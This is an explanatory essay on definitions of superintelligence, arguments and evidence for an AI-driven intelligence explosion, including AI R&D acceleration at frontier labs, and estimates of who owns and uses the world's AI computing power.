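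Hutter argues that speed and intelligence are different, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Legg and Hutter also point out that solving a problem may take little intelligence if there is a very long time to do it, because one can try a huge number of solutions. But a company that needed a new drug this year would probably care little whether its researchers were fast or brilliant.

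If the emulation needed only Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at normal speed, a version running a thousand times faster would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 500 H100s at their peak. The same chips could instead run a thousand copies at normal speed. On Bostrom's account, the fast copy might count as superintelligent while the thousand slower ones, comparable to a large office of people, did not, although both would use the same amount of computation.

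### Services without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a future in which companies offer many specialised AI services, such as translating documents, designing circuits and checking proofs, with no single machine in charge. Other services develop new ones as people need them. This network could handle a growing range of tasks and eventually do any intellectual task better than people can, although each service would have a limited job and perhaps no goals beyond it.

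Whether this is superintelligence depends on what counts as one system. Each service alone is as narrow as Stockfish. The whole network might meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, but so might the world economy, which includes billions of people and has no clear boundary.

One possible test for a network of separate services is whether a user can give it an unfamiliar problem and get back a solution without choosing which services to combine. If so, the network does the job of a general system, and excluding it because its parts are separate seems arbitrary. If a person has to choose the services and combine their results, that person is supplying part of the intelligence.

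### When people have AI too

The same difficulty arises in a research company where people and AI work together. In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds even with no outside force (Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI's agents had found two months earlier. If people with AI are the standard, a machine has to beat teams like this one, and the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model.

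*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in their education and tools. If any tool were allowed, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by limiting people to the technology of 2010.

They also consider a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They reject this partly because it might be far harder to meet. A system would not qualify while people could still add something useful, even if it did 99% of the work.

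A threshold based on unaided people is useful because it stays fixed. If it rose with people's tools, a system could be superintelligent one year and not the next while running the same software on the same chips. But beating the experts of 2010 doesn't show that a machine can outdo the people of its own time. The fixed threshold will also become harder to test, since nobody is likely to keep thousands of experts away from modern tools for ten years. The best substitute is probably to test systems on old problems that whole fields failed to solve before they had AI.

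Another option is to measure difficulty without using people. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) asks models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A sequence's difficulty, in bits, depends on the length of the rule's shortest description and the time a small reference model takes to apply the rule. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the answer.

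Because difficulty is calculated from the rule behind each sequence, Hernández-Orallo can grade problems that no person or model has yet solved. Across 12 models, success rates fell as the sequences got harder (a correlation of −0.79). The scale could measure AI well past human ability, but it tests only one kind of skill, and someone would still have to decide how many bits of difficulty a system must handle to count as superintelligent.

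### What the choice does to the share

The choice of definition can decide whether the prediction comes true. In this invented example, machines do 90% of the world's computation, divided among four kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Share of machine computation | Running total | Running total as a share of all computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single systems far better than anyone at nearly everything | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |
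| Coordinated groups of expert-level agents | 38% | 40% | 36% |
| Networks of specialised services | 25% | 65% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary software | 35% | 100% | 90% |

The superintelligent share of the same computation would be 1.8% if only single systems counted. It would rise to 36% if groups of agents also counted, and to more than half if Drexler's services did too.

Under collective definitions, superintelligent AI is also likely to reach a large share of the world's computation sooner, because no individual member has to be better than a human expert. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would together be superintelligent. Developers could build such a collective by adding hardware and making existing models more efficient, if they could also coordinate so many copies.

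Even if single superintelligent systems existed, they might always do only a small share of the world's computation. A business has little reason to pay for one to process its invoices when a cheaper program can do it. But a superintelligent system might direct those cheaper programs, which raises the separate question of whether their computation should count as its own.

Under a collective definition, the share of computation done by superintelligent AI can also change from hour to hour. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had kept one H100 busy, the group would have used about 0.05% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, for about 1% of a year. If the group counted as superintelligent, those chips would count toward the share only until the agents finished the proof and went back to separate jobs.

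## The argument that machines will become superintelligent

The prediction requires superintelligent systems to exist, under whichever definition one prefers. The philosopher David Chalmers has given one of the most careful general arguments that they will. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from Good's idea that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and breaks it into three premises:

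1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI far more intelligent than any person.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on AI research. The condition doesn't make the argument trivial, because someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't count that impossibility as a defeater and has to reject one of the premises.

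### Human-level AI

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no ordinary computer program could do what a human mind does. Even if they are right, engineers might be able to build a different kind of device that could. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that don't follow an algorithm, but an artificial system could use those processes too.

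Searle and Ned Block objected that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only through behaviour, which is also enough for a forecast about computation. A harder objection is that something non-physical, which nobody could copy, affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

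His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because they became fairly intelligent on separate branches of the evolutionary tree.

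In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used evolution to estimate how much computation developers might need for training. Training would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP if it had to match all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done over evolutionary history. This "evolution anchor" was the highest of her several estimates based on biology. Using all of them, she gave about a 50% chance that AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution would arrive by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

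The evolution anchor now looks far too high. It is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, and models trained with amounts closer to Grok 4's have already solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The lowest anchor, based on the computation one brain does while a person grows up, was too low. It is about 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 was trained with around 20 times as much but didn't come close to an educated adult's range of abilities.

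Whether the first premise has already come true depends on how many weaknesses a system can have and still count as human-level. Today's models, for example, have trouble with pictures.

### From human level to beyond it

The second premise depends on how developers reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

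Chalmers considers two objections, that people happen to be as intelligent as anything can be and that they can't create anything more intelligent than themselves, and finds neither very plausible. A more specific worry is that language models might level off near the ability of the people whose writing they mostly learn from.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and developers' software rewards the successful ones, offers a way past this limit. It doesn't need human examples to copy, but it needs a way to tell which answers succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers trained this way. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller outside fields like programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. So the second premise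 has strong support for problems with checkable answers and weaker support for work that requires judgement.

### From slightly beyond to far beyond

Chalmers supports the third premise by describing a chain of machines that starts with AI₁, the first AI that is more intelligent than its creator. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by a similar margin, AI₂ can do the same, and so on, the chain will eventually reach superintelligence. The margin has to be a ratio, because otherwise the total gain might stay small. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 steps to multiply intelligence by 100.

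The argument relies on what David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were.

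He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it isn't evidence that any actual type of system satisfies it.

In a related argument from 1996, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over designing them. After two years the AI designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point speed would become infinite if physics allowed it.

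Hutter used a comparison of people and dogs to argue that faster thinking isn't the same as greater intelligence. He also described a simulated society in which the minds and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants would notice nothing, though outsiders would see them live through centuries in a day. Chalmers likewise doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. Faster hardware could shorten the time each generation of machines takes to design the next, but it can't make up for a lack of ideas for improving the design.

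### If intelligence isn't a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a collection of many abilities, which different minds have in different mixtures. He rejects the idea of a single scale on which mice rank low, people rank higher and machines will soon pass them. On his view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

Chalmers had already tried to restate his argument without a single scale of intelligence. The restated argument needs an ability, perhaps programming, that makes systems with more of it better at creating systems with still more. It also needs other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase with the first. If both conditions hold, an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific reasoning.

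This answers part of Kelly's objection. A machine can also beat people at every ability even if there is no way to add the abilities up, just as one car can be faster, cheaper and safer than another. But the second condition may fail for some abilities. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he notes that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Rapid self-improvement could then produce systems that are brilliant at programming but mediocre at much else, which most definitions of superintelligence would exclude.

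### When self-improvement speeds up

Progress accelerates only if research output rises faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Each time the software doubles in ability, they do *s* times as much research per month. But the next doubling takes *h* times as much research as the last, because the easier discoveries have already been made. The next doubling therefore takes *h/s* times as long.

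The return on research, *r*, expresses this as one number:

*r = ln(s) / ln(h)*

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is below 1, each takes more. In the following examples, the first doubling takes a year and research output doubles each time, so *s* is 2. In one case the problems get 1.41 times harder with each doubling, and in the other they get four times harder:

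| Doubling | Months needed when r = 2 | Months needed when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 192 |
| Total | 34 (under 3 years) | 372 (31 years) |

In both cases the software ends up 32 times as capable. With a return of 2, any number of further doublings would fit into the next seven months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. With a return of 0.5, progress continues indefinitely but keeps slowing.

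Because the number of chips is fixed in this example, such an explosion wouldn't raise machines' share of the world's computation. But it could raise superintelligent AI's share of machine computation from zero to a large fraction within a few years, as developers switched existing chips to the new software.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that returns would stay high enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the philosophers who predict an explosion have not justified the growth they assume. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes economists who consider the sharp fall in research productivity a basic fact about growth.

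Computer chips are the standard example of research getting harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times over that period, so the number of researchers needed rose by only about 14% per doubling. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled research output, the return would have been about 5, well above what an intelligence explosion requires. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself rule one out. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar point about economic growth in general.

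But twice as many transistors may add much less than twice as much research. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, Thorstad argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If a doubling of transistors raised research output by only 10%, the return would be about 0.7, and progress would slow. So the same history of chips can support either conclusion, depending on how much research a better chip makes possible.

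### The objection from computational complexity

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, gives a reason to expect low returns. He suspects that designing intelligence is one of those problems that get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, if every extra city on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the shortest route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities.

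Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a model based on Naam's argument. In the model, a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and the work needed rises with the square of the intelligence created. The second mind can do twice as much work as the first, but this is only enough to create a mind of intelligence 2.83. The next two minds have intelligences of 3.36 and 3.67, and no later mind exceeds 4.

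That ceiling depends on each mind starting from scratch and having the same amount of time. If each could build on the previous design, intelligence would rise by the same amount every year, without limit. This is the case in the table with a return of 0.5. Naam's assumption would still prevent an explosion, but machines would eventually become superintelligent.

Gwern also argues that complexity theory is a poor guide to what machines can achieve in practice. Its results usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases, while an approximate answer to an ordinary case is often good enough. Researchers have found the shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Chess and Go are also hard in the formal sense, but computers have beaten the best human players at both.

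An AI doesn't have to be efficient in theory to outperform people, because it can run on more hardware or use faster code. These are good replies to the claim that complexity will keep AI near the human level. They are less helpful for estimating *r*, because more hardware can't make up for low returns indefinitely if each improvement requires several times the resources of the last.

### Waiting for experiments

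AI researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If thinking and running experiments each take half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only twice as fast. A less severe assumption is that research output is the square root of the product of labour and computation. Doubling only the labour then multiplies output by 1.41 instead of 2. In the example with a return of 2, this would be just enough to keep up with the rising difficulty, so the explosion would become steady growth.

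Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The need to run experiments could slow the second stage. Davidson thinks recent progress at Anthropic, which has roughly doubled in speed, rules out the view that computation is already a severe limit. It might still become one later. Some algorithms may also work, or show their advantages, only in very large training runs, and researchers with a fixed number of chips couldn't discover those algorithms.

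Better judgement can partly replace computation, because a researcher who chooses the right experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement separately from programming skill by giving models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while another AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

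They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much on average. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

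The result depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored how much computation each attempt used, they found no acceleration, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. They chose problems because they were easy to check and gave quick feedback. Since each attempt had only one chip, the results may not carry over to a laboratory running thousands of experiments at once.

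Models are less good at judging untested ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals, and the researchers could be wrong about which would succeed.

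### Longer tasks

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

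In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and their answers are easy to check.

The same update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so these failures matter more for self-improvement than the small number of tasks might suggest.

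Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real work, and points to data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. This puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at around three hours or a little less, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

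Naam also thinks the gap is growing, based on the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, but OpenAI's averages suggest otherwise. In both months, success fell by 10 or 11 percentage points when task length doubled. At that rate, the improvement since March is equivalent to handling tasks about four times as long, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, which is close to METR's trend. This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, but it suggests that AI is much less capable in real research than on benchmarks, though it is improving about as quickly.

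Performance also varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to estimate the share of the company's research and development that AI leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the measure, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led an estimated 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

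The estimate relies on internal records, which Anthropic's own models rated, so the company's AI was partly assessing itself. It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be greater, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

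METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed-up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, data on training, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people.

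Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise its researchers.

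Training computation had not started growing faster, so it can't explain why progress sped up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Without that help, progress would be perhaps 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR also saw no sign that a lack of data, ideas or computation for experiments would stop further progress within a year, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times as they learned more.

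Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the unredacted evidence allowed several interpretations. The report is still better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR could disclose when its conclusions depended on something it had to leave out.

Other companies have seen less acceleration. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026) that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024, though the two periods overlap, which would hide part of any recent speed-up. OpenAI's researchers also told the company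 that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 models, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an AI agent.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported at the end of November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the gains were very recent, or if AI's help had only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. In the second case, progress would continue at the same rate while AI did more and more of the work, as it does when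 *r* is close to 1.

### Forecasts

Earlier forecasters made large errors in both directions. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, though he later abandoned the estimate. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. But the forecast did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated until 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates nearly all recent evidence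 on AI research.

Many people who specialise in the risks of AI now expect superintelligence much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, is quoted in Mother Jones and thinks an intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all. Cotra, who now works at METR, said a naive reading of some of the evidence implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine picked some of the most alarming statements it could find, and it notes that most people in the field still expect the worst dangers to be years away.

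Small changes in the inputs can also change these forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's organisation, gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's rate of improvement in AI's research judgement with their own estimate, a doubling every three months, the median moved to late 2028. The estimated chance that better judgement alone would be enough to cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. Their trend covers less than a year of models, and they describe the substitution as naive.

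In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at a little less than 50%. Unless there is an effort to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

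METR's findings made Davidson expect AI to fully automate AI research considerably sooner, but only moderately increased his confidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed amount of computation. He still considers both outcomes plausible. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

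## Who holds the world's computing power now

A superintelligent system built in the next few years would probably run on chips that somebody already owns or has ordered. At the end of 2025, five large technology companies owned about 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the hardware they used.

### One data centre, four holders

Holding computing power can mean owning the hardware, renting it, being the program that runs on it, or deciding what it does. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, each description fits a different party.

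SpaceX owns the centre through its acquisition of the AI developer xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole centre, which would give it over 220,000 more Nvidia chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, but it was growing at a rate of 80-fold. The chips run Anthropic's model Claude, and customers decide most of what Claude does from minute to minute, for example by asking it to fix software.

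SpaceX also keeps some control. Its head, Elon Musk, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the formal announcement had no such clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract had one. The software developer Simon Willison assumed that Musk himself would judge what counted as harm.

SpaceX can also end the lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported a base term of 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the arrangement had since grown from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, and that neither side could give notice before January 2027.

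The prediction is about how much computation superintelligent systems will do, so the most literal sense of "holding" computing power here is being the program that runs on it. The available statistics measure the other senses better.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The share is uncertain by several percentage points, but both estimates show a similar rise.

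Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings mainly from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of this revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

Epoch AI then compared these estimates with what the companies say they spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a smaller share of Meta's spending than in 2024. That seemed unlikely for a company investing so heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

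Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Epoch AI counts each company as the owner of all the chips it designs. This makes the five companies' share of all AI computing power higher than their share of Nvidia's sales. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

The other owners include Chinese companies, SpaceX, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Some businesses and research laboratories also buy their own chips. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though Epoch AI thinks companies own most of that hardware. Epoch AI's main figures leave out chips smuggled into China. They also simplify joint ownership, such as outside investors' stakes in some of xAI's data centres.

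### Who uses them

A frontier developer's use of chips is harder to estimate than a cloud company's purchases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column compares them with the 16 million that were running at the time, if chips take about three months to go into service after their sale:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
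|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI used this capacity to estimate the number of chips, based on the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling and the power each one draws. As a check, it made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

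The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger margin of error here because a competitor may be mistaken or biased.

Google DeepMind's figure takes several steps. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall:

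*3.4 million × 46% ≈ 1.6 million*

The figure for Meta also depends on a guess about how the company divides its chips. That guess is based partly on an offhand podcast remark that 50% to 60% of the chips went to recommender systems.

If chips took six months to go into service, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five developers' 6.13 million would be 51% of them. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Epoch AI derives those from the chips their parent companies own. Lowering those two estimates brings the five developers' combined share to about 48%. They probably used less than half in either case, though it could have been close to half. OpenAI's share was between 10% and 15%.

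The answer changes again if one groups computing power by the AI models it runs instead of by company. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise it by up to a quarter. Epoch AI does count chips used in similar arrangements in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

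Only about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference, and the rest went to research and training. The inference half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the world's running total. It served around a billion people, so each H100-equivalent had more than a thousand users on average.

### What the rest of the AI chips do

The largest known use outside the frontier developers is probably recommending posts, videos and advertisements. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that Meta used about 0.8 million H100-equivalents for its core business, mostly for such recommendations, and that Google used about 0.7 million internally for work unrelated to DeepMind, including advertising, search and translation. These uses together made up about a tenth of the world's running AI computing power, nearly as much as OpenAI used in total.

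These uses make a lot of money. Over a year, the time people spent on Facebook rose 5%, and the time they spent on Instagram videos rose 30%. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of both increases. It therefore has good reason to keep buying chips for these uses, even if language models become far more capable.

About 8 million H100-equivalents remain, half of the total. Cloud customers rent many of these chips. Epoch AI thinks the likely uses include smaller developers' language models, image and video generation, robot control and biology research. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but it is unclear how much computing power this takes. Some of the chips may be idle.

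### Computing outside AI chips

AI chips do only part of the world's machine computation, and it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's most advanced logic chips in 2025. Most of the rest presumably went into phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

The best-known attempt to measure the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information is a 2011 paper by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. They used more than 1,000 sources and covered 60 kinds of technology, from paper to Blu-ray discs. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity was growing by 58% a year. Phones had 6% of it that year, when Apple released the first iPhone, according to Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*.

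If growth had continued at 58% a year after 2007, general-purpose computers would have reached about 2.4 × 10²² instructions a second by 2025. This is close to the peak speed of the AI chips sold by then, 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. But the comparison is rough, because an instruction isn't equivalent to a FLOP and the estimate extends the trend by eighteen years. No equally broad count seems to exist for the 2020s.

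Official statistics don't fill the gap. China reported 280 exaflops (280 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) of computing power for 2024, including 90 exaflops (32%) of AI computing, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). CAICT's earlier *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* counted only servers in its figure for general-purpose computing. The number of chips that a total represents also depends heavily on numerical precision. Ninety exaflops is the peak output of about 45,000 H100s on 8-bit numbers, or 1.5 million on 32-bit numbers.

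#### Phones

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the smartphones sold from 2020 to 2024 have a combined peak of 9,278 exaflops (about 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers. The paper's totals and averages imply that about nine billion phones were sold in that period, or 1.7 to 2 billion a year. That is twice the number in operation in mid-2025, which Peter Jarich puts at 4.5 billion in *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*. If each phone in operation does about 10¹² FLOP/s, close to the average for recent models, the total is 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

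Sixteen million H100s would reach only about 10²¹ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so by that measure phones have several times the capacity of AI chips. On 8-bit numbers, which suit AI better, phones would match AI chips if the average phone could do 7 trillion operations a second. Manufacturers claim over 40 trillion for the best phone chips, but Jarich admits that very few phones have them.

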